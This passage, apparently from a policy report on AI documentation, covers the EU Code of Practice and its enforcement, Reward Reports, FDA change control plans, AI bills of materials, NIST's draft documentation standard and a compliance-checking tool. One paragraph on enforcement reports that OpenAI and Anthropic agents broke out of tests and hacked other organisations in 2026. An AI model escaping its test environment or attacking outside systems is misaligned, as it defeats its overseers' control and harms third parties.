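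xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign anything. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. None of these companies escapes Article 53 by staying out of the Code, and a company that doesn't sign must explain to the AI Office how its own measures comply.

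No signatory appears to have published a completed form. The nearest equivalent is from a non-signatory, the Swiss AI Initiative, whose model card for *Apertus 70B 2509* has a section headed "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice". Apertus is an open model whose makers also release their training scripts and intermediate versions, so they have fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI does. Developers of open models may therefore be the most likely to publish the form, even though the Act exempts many free and open-source models from the two documentation duties. The exemption applies if the models don't pose systemic risk and their makers publish the parameters, architecture and usage information.

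This makes adoption hard to measure. Signing shows that a company has promised to keep the documentation, but only the company and anyone who has received the answers know how good they are. Outsiders can't count the missing answers the way Liang and colleagues did with model cards on Hugging Face.

### Trade secrets and paperwork

AI companies regard details of their training data and methods as valuable secrets. The form covers both, so it limits who sees what. Downstream firms, some of which may compete with the developer, receive no information about the training process. Regulators must keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. These strong protections make it difficult to argue that the AI Office shouldn't see the form.

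The harder disputes will be over requests from downstream firms. Latham & Watkins note that developers can apparently invoke trade secrets in response. The hiring company might ask how the model performs on applications from older people and be told that the results are confidential. It can then complain to the European Commission through the channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints are confidential but not anonymous, and must give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. A small firm that depends on one supplier may decide that complaining is too risky.

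Andrews reported when the Code came out that companies had also attacked EU digital rules in general as too burdensome. The Commission replies that signing the Code reduces the administrative burden, because a company that follows an agreed method doesn't have to invent and defend its own.

The form is short, with recommended lengths that add up to about 3,000 words, roughly a tenth of the average system card in Campsie and colleagues' sample. Only about 1,100 of those words are for downstream firms. Writing them is probably the easy part, because a developer also has to trace where its data came from, estimate the energy it used and keep the answers current. This could be a lot of work for a company that didn't keep good records during training, but a company that can't say where its data came from has a problem beyond paperwork. The complaint is more reasonable when applied to the safety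 and security chapter, since even Latham & Watkins, who see legal advantages in following the chapter, expect it to take significant administrative effort.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules and promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

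The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation, and that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so the article gives the recipients' perspective.

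The best-known cases concern the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of tests and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. The AI Office asked both companies for more information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, and even a complete Model Documentation Form would have answered almost none of these questions.

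By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests.

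National authorities, the form's second audience, have been slower to get organised. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight EU countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, so they are the most likely to compare a developer's form with a hiring company's technical file. They will have little reason to ask for either document until those rules apply.

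## Reward Reports and change control plans: documenting systems that keep changing

Most AI documentation describes a product as it was at release. The description can become wrong when the developer retrains the model, someone changes its settings, or people start using it differently. Some systems also change the world they learn from. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts crime from arrest records. If police send more patrols to the areas it picks, they make more arrests there, and retraining the software on those arrests makes the same areas look even worse. A model card could report the first version's accuracy correctly and still leave out this feedback loop.

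### How often a document is out of date

Frequent releases cause trouble even for a diligent provider. Suppose it releases a new version every T days and takes L days after each release to revise the document:

share of time out of date = L ÷ T, if L is less than T

share of time out of date = 100%, if L is equal to T or greater

The table is an illustration for a provider that needs five days for each revision.

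| Days between releases | Calculation | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 ÷ 60 | 8% |
| 14 | 5 ÷ 14 | 36% |
| 3 | 5 is greater than 3 | 100% |

With releases three days apart, the document for each version appears two days after the next version has replaced it. Readers are always one or two versions behind, even if the provider can work on two revisions at once. A provider that has to finish one revision before starting another falls further behind with every release.

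The formula is strict in counting a document as out of date even if the new version changes almost nothing. But it leaves out changes that happen without a release, such as users finding a new purpose for a chatbot. It also assumes that the provider revises the document for every new version, which OpenAI did not do when it made GPT-4o more flattering.

A provider can shorten the delay by having software revise the document, or remove it by doing most of the writing before the change. Both methods work best for expected changes, but Gilbert and colleagues were more interested in unexpected ones.

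### What a Reward Report records

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical score called the reward. A Reward Report explains what goes into that score and why, how the system might affect its surroundings, and when people will review it. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) first proposed the idea. The full template also covers systems that developers retrain on new data from time to time, and chatbots that learn from users' ratings.

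Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards could not replace Reward Reports. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected of it, or what evidence would challenge those expectations. Customers may also keep using the same programming interface while the provider replaces the model behind it.

The template has six sections. The paper's most detailed example is a hypothetical traffic controller at a motorway exit between Oakland and Berkeley, in California. The controller sends speed and lane recommendations to self-driving cars, which smooth out the traffic around them.

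| Section | What it records | Entry for the traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact | The state transport department, Caltrans, runs it |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, other measures to watch, known failures | Aims for steady speeds and safe gaps; staff also watch congestion |
| Institutional interface | People affected and how they can object | Both cities can contest its performance every six weeks |
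| Implementation | Reward formula, data, retraining | Caltrans retrains it at least every six weeks |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch | A simulation of 800 metres of road |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, update triggers, changelog | Any collision or near miss prompts a review |

The "optimisation intent" section separates the measures that the system is designed to optimise from "oversight metrics", which people monitor but the system is not designed to optimise. This is useful because a system may improve the measures it optimises by making something else worse.

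### The diesel problem

The controller's reward at any moment, with speeds in metres per second and gaps in seconds, is:

reward = 25 − |25 − overall speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall of gaps below one second)

If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the self-driving cars are each half a second too close to the vehicle in front, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 19.9. The slow traffic lowers the reward by five points, and the short gaps lower it by only a tenth of a point. Noise, air pollution and traffic in nearby streets don't affect the reward, because the formula does not include them.

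The example's changelog shows how this goes wrong. Caltrans starts using the controller in January 2021. In February it performs worse than in simulation, so engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the controller. In April officials notice that the controller slows down diesel vehicles. Because nobody has complained and accidents have not risen, they leave the controller unchanged but add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics. In May they record a significant fall in the number of diesel vehicles using the exit.

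In June, residents of neighbouring Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles driving past their homes. Officials consult the changelog, work out that the controller has been discouraging those vehicles from using the exit, and set up a task force. By then the controller is within the desired limits on its main performance measures, so a card with only those measures would have made it look successful.

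The changelog helped officials explain the problem, but they called the emergency meeting ten weeks after the first warning. Because the case is invented, it can't show that a real transport department would read its changelog or connect the two events.

The examples also show how hard it is to keep such a long document consistent by hand. In the traffic report, the section on known failures dates the first record of the diesel problem to version 0.3, but the changelog dates it to version 0.4. Another example covers the real history of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. According to its report, the site began ranking films partly by popularity in version 4.0, with a weight of 10%. The changelog entry for that version lists a new interface, new recommendation options and a new source of film posters, but omits this change to what the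 system was optimising.

For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, the template was most useful for finding gaps. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot on conversations with the public, but had not said how often, or what behaviour would lead the company to take it offline. Users gave a thumbs up to only about 4% of messages and rarely reported problems. The Reward Report warns that the chatbot could be much ruder or less helpful than these ratings suggest, because most people don't bother to rate an ordinary reply.

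### Who uses Reward Reports

The Reward Reports website offers a template and a guide for contributors, but lists no organisation that has adopted the template. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* teaches the idea, though the course is not fully independent of the paper, because Lambert, who co-wrote it, worked at Hugging Face when it came out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists Reward Reports among ways to document AI. There is no sign that any company keeps a Reward Report on its own product.

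This isn't very surprising, because the template asks for a lot of work, including regular meetings with the people affected, and a company that does it gets no legal or commercial benefit. By contrast, a US medical device maker that documents its future changes can then make them without another review.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The FDA traditionally reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. To change the device significantly, the maker generally has to apply again. The official description stays accurate because the change has to wait for the review. For AI devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 151 days on the most common route, which is for devices similar to one already on the market. At that pace, a maker could not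 release an improved model every 60 days.

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of AI devices get approval for some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". It issued final guidance in December 2024, summarised in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August 2025 and describes the three parts of a plan. The table gives an example of each part for an imaginary tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs.

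| Part of the plan | What the maker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the reason for it | Retrain the model twice a year on new images, to miss fewer cases |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Test on patients who were not in the training data; release only if the model finds 90% of collapsed lungs |
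| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks | The new model may raise more false alarms, so the protocol also sets a limit on those |

According to the FDA, the protocol covers data handling, retraining, performance tests and the procedure for releasing an update. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) notes that the FDA recommends a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to which change when a plan contains several. The draft guidance covers all medical devices, with or without AI.

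For example, when the FDA authorised Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, it also authorised the tool's change control plan. When the maker later updated the model, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. No patient could appear in both the training data and the test data. The maker also had to check that the update was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

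A change control plan binds the maker much more firmly than a promise to update a model card. The maker commits to the tests and the pass marks before it knows the results, so it can't switch to an easier test if they are disappointing.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

The FDA does not let makers put every change in a plan. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists the main exclusions in the agency's draft for all devices: changes that fix a safety problem or respond to a recall, changes that add new groups of patients, and changes that may need new clinical data, with some exceptions for laboratory tests.

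Safety fixes are excluded, even though they are the most urgent changes, because the FDA accepts a plan on the understanding that the device is safe to begin with, and a safety problem casts doubt on that. Excluding changes that extend a device to new patients is consistent with the argument for reporting results separately by group. If the makers of the X-ray tool tested it only on adults, a protocol for adults provides no evidence about children.

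Makers cannot copy each other's plans. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that, according to the FDA's draft, a change suitable for one device's plan may not suit another's. The three-part form works for any device, but the content depends on the product and its risks.

Makers must still go back to the FDA when a change outside their plans is significant enough. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA cleared 12 AI devices through the Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a maker's own product. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports that these changes affected the models' outputs, the patient populations and how the products fitted into clinical work, among other things.

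### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). Plans were less common among radiology devices (15 of 125, or 12%) than among other devices (13 of 43, or 30%).

Almost all of those makers must have applied before the final guidance appeared that December. Later figures don't show that the share rose afterwards. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, puts it at 10.2% by 2025. Innolitics found that the records of 12 of the 86 AI devices authorised in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, mentioned a plan. These counts may not be strictly comparable, but none suggests that plans have become normal. A research letter on devices from 2023 to 2025 called the low use a "missed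 opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are still unsure what the FDA expects. Some may also not need a plan because they don't intend to change their models. The figures also don't show how many makers with a plan have used it.

Even if more companies adopted change control plans, they would still test each new version only for problems they foresaw. The traffic controller could have passed every test in such a plan, because nobody thought to test its effect on diesel vehicles. Ideally, a company with a changing product would have both a plan for the changes it expects and something like a Reward Report for effects it discovers later.

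### AI bills of materials

Software can reduce the delay by writing the record itself. Manufacturers have long kept a bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. Software companies adopted the idea to find out quickly whether a program contained a faulty component. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets and licences, in a format that other software can read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the existing software formats do not capture everything in an AI system, and newer versions have begun to add what is missing. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a tool that produces these records in one such format, SPDX 3.0.

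A program can generate such a list in seconds or minutes, so L in the formula becomes almost zero, but the program can only list what it finds. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The table shows how often some fields were present and gives an assessment of whether software could keep them current.

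| Field | Share of records | Could software keep it current? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% | Yes, by copying them |
| Licence | 73% | Yes, once a person has chosen the licence |
| Training datasets | 39% | It can log their names, but a person must judge whether they suit a new use |
| Technical limitations | 17% | It can repeat old tests, but a person must explain the results and think of new weaknesses |
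| Safety risk assessment | 10% | No, because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable |
| Energy use | 0.02% | Yes, by measuring it during training |
| Intended use | 0% | No, because this is the provider's decision |
| Ethical considerations | 0% | No |

The zero counts are probably too low. The tool also found no performance measures in any of the records, yet Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4% of an earlier set of Hugging Face cards. The tool may miss information that developers write as ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations could affect which fields appear.

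Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) contained anything more meaningful than placeholder text. The tool also scores each record's completeness out of 100, including 20 points for basic structure that every record has. No record scored below 46.6. Many of the top-scoring records, at 68.7, were for repackaged or compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama. Compression can affect a model's accuracy, so documentation copied from the original could be wrong even if it is complete.

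This is a problem for proposals to enforce documentation automatically. Yang and colleagues suggest building checks into the software that companies use to release their products, to block releases with insufficient documentation. This would prevent missing cards, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) report in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* that nearly a third of the models on Hugging Face had no documentation file in December 2025. But a developer in a hurry could pass a check for empty fields by typing a meaningless sentence.

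Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to automate updates to the templates as well, because these lag behind the technology. Their software compares the headings and vocabulary of Hugging Face cards with those in NIST's draft standard, so that the standard's editors can see what developers have started to write about. This could reveal useful new topics, but the editors should not use it to decide which old ones to drop. Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat common practice as best practice, and most developers leave out their models' limitations, so a template based on common practice would leave them out too.

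### Dividing the work between software and people

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 studies of their use, and identifies how much documentation to automate as one of the main decisions for an organisation. The designers of datasheets and FactSheets had already disagreed about this.

The FDA's plans suggest a sensible way to divide testing between people and software. People choose the tests and the pass marks in advance, and software can run them on every new version. People need to step in again when a version fails, when the product reaches new users, or when complaints suggest that the tests are missing something. For instance, software could have logged every change to the traffic controller's speeds, but someone still had to connect the diesel figures with the noise in Emeryville.

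When releases are only a few days apart, nobody will have time to reconsider every written entry. The provider can at least disclose this by letting written entries expire when their conditions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues would do with test results. If a developer replaces the model behind a product, software could update the version number immediately and mark the section on limitations "last reviewed for the previous model".

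## NIST's draft standard: a common core with profiles for each context

Most documentation templates suit one kind of product, one group of readers or one country's laws. NIST aims to create one that any organisation can use for any dataset or model, and it published a draft, NIST AI 300-1, in July 2026. The shared core is very small, and NIST leaves most of the detail to profiles for particular sectors, kinds of model or levels of risk.

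### From a US draft to an international standard

NIST calls the document a "zero draft" because it comes before the formal process of writing a standard. That process depends on consensus among experts and can be slow, and many people with relevant knowledge never take part. NIST therefore takes comments from anyone, writes a detailed proposal and passes it to a standards body, hoping the experts there will agree sooner.

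NIST published an outline in September 2025 and the full draft on 30 July 2026, and took comments on the draft until 16 September. It may revise the draft only once more before submitting it to INCITS/AI, an industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. The final standard would be voluntary for companies and could differ a lot from the draft, because after the submission NIST will be "just one voice among many", as Amironesei and Dunietz put it.

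The groups that commented on the outline wanted different things. BSA's *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Extended Outline* (2025) argued that regulators, business customers and the public need different amounts of detail, and that NIST had put all of it in one public document. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, also worried about exposing trade secrets about data and training, and asked NIST to show how its template matched existing ones, such as those in California and the EU. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the same outline for distinguishing between audiences. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the outline covered too little and asked for clearer advice on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level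 guidance*.

The July draft is closer to what BSA wanted than NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), under which all the fields in the template "should be provided". BSA exaggerated when it wrote that the outline "necessarily requires" companies to disclose secrets, because "should" marks a recommendation in standards language. But the July draft is less demanding because it makes most of the fields optional. It also turns the detailed lists in the outline's appendices into "default profiles", which companies can choose as a stricter option. It has no separate tiers for different readers, and it still excludes whole systems.

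### Eight fields for a model

The core template has eight top-level fields for a model and seven for a dataset. The table lists the model fields and each one's level of requirement in the core template and the default profile.

| Field | What it can contain | Core template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer, release date | Required | Required |
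| Intended use | Tasks, sectors, unsuitable uses | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, owners | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model on specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Training method and data | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Tests, results, analyses of risk | Optional | Recommended |
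| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies and codes that the provider followed | Recommended | Recommended |

The one required field must contain enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one the document describes. This would help in cases such as OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

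Oddly, the core template recommends governance but not evaluation. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the governance field can help readers judge whether a provider met its obligations and followed suitable policies. That is useful to a compliance department, but most buyers would probably rather know how well the model works.

The core template is stricter about where information goes than about whether a company provides it. Any field in a document must contain information that matches the field's description and nothing irrelevant. If a document includes information that belongs in one of the template's fields, that field must be present and contain the information or a reference to it. For instance, a company that publishes accuracy figures can't mention them only in an introduction. Fields can contain prose, structured values, links or smaller fields, and companies can add their own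 top-level fields.

### What a profile can change

Anyone can write a profile, including a hospital association, a regulator or a single company. A profile can add fields, divide existing fields into subfields, and set rules for filling them in. It can also change a top-level field from optional to recommended or required, or from recommended to required, but it can't make a top-level field less strict. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz write that a profile for medical datasets would probably require a subfield for a privacy policy, while a profile for astronomical images would probably leave it optional.

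The requirements can also depend on conditions. For example, a profile could require the privacy policy only if the dataset contains personal information. A profile can also specify when a company must leave something out. A profile for biology models might require public documents to omit details that would help an attacker.

A profile that requires a subfield also requires the field above it, but requiring a field doesn't make its subfields required. For example, if a hospital profile requires a figure for missed allergies under "Evaluation", every document that conforms to the profile must have an evaluation field with that figure in it. If the profile required only the evaluation field, a company could fill it with a single sentence about something else.

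Profiles could preserve templates that governments have dropped. For example, a group of American hospitals could rewrite HTI-1's list of 31 attributes as a profile and require every seller to conform to it, including those without certified health record software.

However, the rule against loosening applies only to the core template. A sector that dislikes the default profile can write another with fewer requirements. Two documents that conform to different profiles may therefore share only the field that identifies the model.

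### What a claim of conformity means

A company that claims to follow the standard must specify whether its document conforms to the core template or to a particular profile. The difference matters to buyers because a document can conform to the core template by doing little more than identifying the model and putting whatever else the company chose to disclose under the right headings. A demanding profile could require much more.

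A company can leave out anything that a profile only recommends and still claim conformity. But an organisation that certifies documents can treat those recommendations as requirements, and a large buyer could do much the same in a contract.

A document can conform to the standard without anyone having checked its contents. Amironesei and Dunietz write that documents "should" be factual, based on evidence and up to date, so these are recommendations. Buyers would still need an audit or their own tests to verify what a document says.

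### The default profile and the analysis of risks

The default profile for models has 71 entries, counting the eight top-level fields. Only three are always required: the identifying field, a brief description of the model, and a version number for the document itself. The version number is a good addition. If each edition of GPT-6 Astra's card had one, a hospital that had copied a HealthBench score could easily tell whether the score came from the edition before OpenAI's correction.

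Another six entries are required only under certain conditions. For example, if the provider has planned a date for withdrawing the model, it must disclose that date. If it documents its tests separately for several tasks, it must indicate which task each set of results covers.

The "risk and impact analyses" entry covers the model's known weaknesses, risks and effects, with evidence. The profile never requires this entry, so a provider can omit it and still conform. It recommends the entry if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this model or a similar one. That recommendation would nearly always apply to a general-purpose language model, since people have documented plenty of harm from similar models. The provider should then describe the risks that remain after its safeguards and, for a generative model, the possibility of illegal output, such as child sexual abuse material.

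The default profile for datasets is stricter, as it requires an analysis under the same condition of publicly documented harm. If journalists showed that a dataset had led to discrimination against disabled people, its provider would have to include an analysis to conform, but a model's provider would not have to if the same discrimination were traced to the model. Amironesei and Dunietz give no reason for the difference, and it seems hard to justify, because people mostly come into contact with models, not the data behind them.

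A model's document might include a risk analysis indirectly, because a provider describing its training data must use the default dataset profile, including the requirement about risks. But the provider can relax the profile's requirements if it doesn't have the information or can't reveal it, so a company that wanted to avoid discussing risks probably could.

The condition also depends on what the public knows, so the risk entry remains optional if a provider discovers a serious problem in its own tests before anyone else does. A separate entry on performance limitations partly covers such cases, because the profile recommends it when tests have revealed limits that users might not notice.

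Some of the most useful information from earlier templates is also optional in the draft, including separate results for different groups of people and tests by outsiders. For outside tests, the draft suggests sensible details to include, such as who did the testing, what they examined and how much access they had.

The profile needs more editing. It refers readers to entry 1.7.3 to find out when version information is required, but that entry does not exist.

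### Detail, readability and keeping up to date

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that the qualities they want in a document conflict. Details about training data help a buyer judge a model, but they can reveal business secrets or private information about the people in the data. A thorough document answers more questions but takes more effort to read and write. Documenting a model throughout its development gives companies a better record but adds to their staff's work.

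Detailed documents are harder to keep up to date, which matters most for products that change often. If a company releases a new version every 14 days and needs seven days to revise a full document, the document is out of date half the time. A short document that takes a day to revise would be out of date only about 7% of the time, but it might not contain what a hospital needs.

The draft suggests ways to reduce these conflicts. Companies can write separate versions for different readers, but then they have more documents to maintain. They can also arrange a document so that readers can skip the technical parts. The most useful option is to build the document from separate pieces, so that companies can replace one without rewriting the others.

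For example, if a developer trains a model on a dataset that already has a document, the developer should refer to that document instead of copying it, and record only its own changes to the dataset, such as removing all the medical records before training. This is safer than copying because there is only one original to correct. But as with OpenAI's addenda, a reader has to consult two documents and combine them correctly.

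Beyond this, NIST leaves each organisation to settle the conflicts according to its own circumstances and objectives. A standard for every sector can hardly avoid this, but it gives companies a lot of freedom, and one could leave out a bad test result and claim that it was keeping the document short.

### Why NIST left out systems and filters

NIST originally considered having the standard cover whole systems, and many commenters wanted it to. NIST decided against this in the 2025 outline because system documentation raises many extra questions, such as how several models interact, and because researchers and companies have less experience with it. The July draft also leaves out whole systems, for much the same reasons.

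Few agents have a system card of their own, so there is little experience to draw on. An international standard based on so few examples could easily make a bad format permanent.

The draft also excludes filters that check a model's output, even when a company always supplies them with the model. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST found no principled way to include some components around a model and exclude others. If the standard covered an output filter, it would be hard to explain why it didn't cover the standing instructions, the search engine or the tools. They asked reviewers to suggest a better boundary.

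This boundary is clear but produces some strange results. Under NIST's definition, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model, so one document could describe both without mentioning the safeguards that distinguish them. Anthropic could add its own top-level field to describe the safeguards, and OpenAI could do the same for its models, but the standard would not ensure that the two descriptions were comparable.

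### One model in three products

Commenters asked for completed examples, but the draft doesn't have any yet, so the following example is invented. Three companies use the same language model without changing its parameters. One sells a coding assistant, and another sells a tool that summarises hospital notes. The third sells a tool that reads disability benefit claims and picks out the ones an official should examine closely.

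Each of the three companies wants to publish a document about its product under NIST's eight headings, starting from the model developer's published document. This example applies the draft beyond its scope, since a document about the model alone would be the same for all three. But it shows how much of the developer's document a company could reuse.

| Field | Coding assistant | Note summariser | Claims tool | Reason |
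|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Copied | Copied | Copied | All three use the same version of the model |
| Intended use | Written anew | Written anew | Written anew | Each company has chosen one purpose out of many |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Copied | Copied with checks | Copied with checks | The developer may restrict medical uses or decisions about benefits |
| Design | Copied | Copied | Copied | Nobody has changed the model |
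| Training | Copied | Copied with checks | Copied with checks | Patient records or old benefit decisions in the data could cause problems |
| Evaluation | Copied with checks | Written anew | Written anew | The developer tested coding, but not these notes or claims |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Copied with checks | Written anew | Written anew | Hospitals and claimants need their own ways to report mistakes |
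| Governance | Written anew | Written anew | Written anew | Each company has its own policies and reviews |

The coding company can copy four of the eight fields unchanged because its product is close to the use the developer planned for. Each of the others can copy only two. The coding company still has to check the developer's test results, because its own software determines which files the model receives and which commands it runs, and that can change the quality of the code and the safety of the product.

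Copying would do the most damage in the evaluation field. For example, the developer might report that the model answers 95% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. The hospital company might then review 400 summaries of notes that mention an allergy and find that 12 (3%) omit the allergy. The exam score is accurate, but a hospital that relied on it would not know that the model sometimes leaves out allergies.

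The benefits company has to look for something else. It could measure how often the tool sends valid claims for closer examination, which delays payment. If the tool does this to 10% of valid claims from native English speakers and 18% of those from other people, the second group will more often wait longer for money they are owed. The developer could not have measured this, because it doesn't have the claims.

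The field on usage rights is easier to complete but just as important. All three companies have the same licence, but if the developer forbids fully automated decisions about benefits, the third company needs to describe its tool accurately and make sure its customers don't let the tool refuse claims by itself.

Maintenance information is partly reusable. All three companies can copy the developer's planned withdrawal date for the model. The hospital company also has to explain how a doctor can report a bad summary, and the benefits company should monitor how often officials or courts overturn decisions that involved its tool.

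The hospital tool also shows what NIST loses by excluding filters. If the company added a filter to stop the tool from discussing illegal drugs, the filter might delete a patient's history of heroin use from a summary, and an anaesthetist might need that information. The model's original summary would have been good, so a document about the model alone would not reveal the problem.

The table would change if the hospital company trained the model further on its own notes. Under NIST's definition, the new parameters would make it a different model. The company would have to rewrite the identifying and training fields, and it could name the original model in an optional "lineage" entry. NIST's definition applies however small the change is, whereas the EU's rule generally exempts small changes.

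The one field that the core template requires is among the two that all three companies can copy without changes. Intended use, which all three have to write anew, is optional, and so is evaluation. Companies can therefore leave out the information that a hospital or a claimant would most need written specifically for the product.

The developer can still make the companies' work easier. Under the default profile, it could publish separate results for each task, such as fixing bugs or summarising documents, and would have to label each set with the use tested. The hospital company could then find the results for summaries directly, or see that there were none.

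### PASTA: checking one description against several laws

BSA wanted NIST to show how its template relates to existing rules. A company that could describe its product once and check that description against several laws would avoid a lot of repeated work. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents software that attempts this for small teams without lawyers.

The user fills in an expanded model card, which can describe a product still being designed. PASTA compares the card with five sets of rules: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, California's consumer privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian AI bill that lapsed in January 2025.

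The software first puts all the laws into a common format, paragraph by paragraph, and groups the paragraphs into small pieces. A language model then compares parts of the card with pieces of each law and scores how relevant each piece is and how likely the product is to violate it. The EU's AI Act, the California law and the Canadian bill alone contain more than 74,000 words, so PASTA saves money by skipping comparisons that are unlikely to be informative. The user receives a coloured chart of possible problems and recommendations for fixing them.

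A check against all five takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. By comparison, the commercial platform VerifyWise costs $799 a month and Collibra's costs $170,000 a year, although both also do other work, such as testing models and keeping a register of a company's systems.

To test PASTA's accuracy, the researchers compared its scores with the consensus of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for violations, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the cases in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. PASTA is therefore better at finding the relevant parts of a law than at judging whether a product violates them.

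Between 87% and 94% of PASTA's scores were within one point of the experts', but this is a loose measure of agreement. On a five-point scale, for example, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point whenever the experts answered 2, 3 or 4. PASTA seems good enough to produce a list of questions for a lawyer, but a company shouldn't treat a clean result as legal advice.

Twelve practitioners also tried the software, taking 28 minutes on average to fill in the card. They described this as demanding but useful for thinking about their design. They were confident that they could identify the risks under each law, though they may have been wrong.

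A first check against five sets of rules takes only half an hour, but PASTA's results depend entirely on what the user writes. The benefits company might write that an official reviews every claim the tool picks out, and PASTA could not detect that the officials spend ten seconds on each. A document that followed only NIST's core template would also be a poor starting point, because these laws mostly cover products and how people use them, which the template excludes.

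### Does one required field standardise anything?

A critic could argue that NIST's core template standardises almost nothing. A company could claim conformity by publishing one line with a model's name and exact version. The template would allow the uneven disclosure that NTIA criticised in 2024, and would even let companies omit the headings.

NIST replies that the core has to work for every kind of organisation, model and country. If it required a privacy policy, for example, people who publish images of galaxies would have to write one needlessly. Amironesei and Dunietz also argue that documentation has to be manageable for organisations with few staff, and that even superficial documentation may build more trust than none. Sectors that need more can write profiles. Because the standard is voluntary, a loose version that many companies used would achieve more than a strict one that they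 all ignored.

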